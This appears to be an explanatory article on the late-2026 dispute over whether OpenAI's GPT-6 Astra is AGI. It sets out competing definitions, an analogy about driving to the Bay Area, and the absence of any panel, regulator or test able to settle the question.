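Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who makes the clearest case that AGI already exists, gives Astra little credit for it. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. He argues that predicting the next word in any possible text requires so much knowledge of the world that language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that makes all the others possible. Musser notes that this is untrue of people, since those who lose language to brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning.

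His argument is about breadth, and the first language models were broad but unreliable. By that standard, AGI came years before September 2026. If competence is also required, the answer depends on results like those in the table. Forrester, a consultancy, combines the two views in its title, saying that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent".

StudioMeyer's post gives a different reason for thinking Brockman may be right. People arguing about AGI mostly treated a model as a reference book that answers questions, but Astra can open a design program, move the parts, save the file and go on to the next job. This answers the objection that models could only talk, but not Marcus's doubt about how often such work goes wrong.

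### Why the disagreement grew

Huxiu argues that AGI has not arrived because people are still disputing whether it has. It points to six representative evaluations of Astra that support six different verdicts, and reasons that the dispute would be over if a system had really crossed the threshold.

A comparison by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who likens AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive, suggests otherwise. Suppose a group of friends sets out from New York, about 2,900 miles away. One means San Francisco and another means San Jose, some 50 miles apart. At the start, the difference doesn't matter because they all agree to drive west. With 50 miles left, it determines which road they take. When they reach Oakland, a friend who meant only "the Bay Area" will say they have arrived, but the one who meant San Jose will disagree.

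On this account, because the definition of AGI is vague, we should expect people to disagree about whether it has arrived when we are close to it. Huxiu is right that this disagreement rules out the possibility that Astra meets every serious definition of AGI, but it is not evidence that Astra meets none of them.

The comparison may also understate the remaining distance. San Francisco and San Jose are an hour apart, but it can take years of research to get from meeting one definition of AGI to meeting another. AI had met Agüera y Arcas's threshold by 2023, while a criterion that includes roofing depends on robots that nobody has built yet.

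### Who could settle it

The Next Web observed that in September 2026 AGI had no agreed definition, no independent test and no regulator to certify it. Government reviews of new models were no substitute. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had called for an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. That panel was the closest thing to an official judge, but the companies dropped it in April. Among the remaining judges, Metaculus's administrators apply only the rules of their own questions, and the Marcus–Brundage panel rules only on the bet. ARC Prize, which runs its own benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

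OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Brockman had expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall somewhere among three models, all of which are now out. The argument continued, and in late November Shane Legg was still forecasting minimal AGI as a future development.
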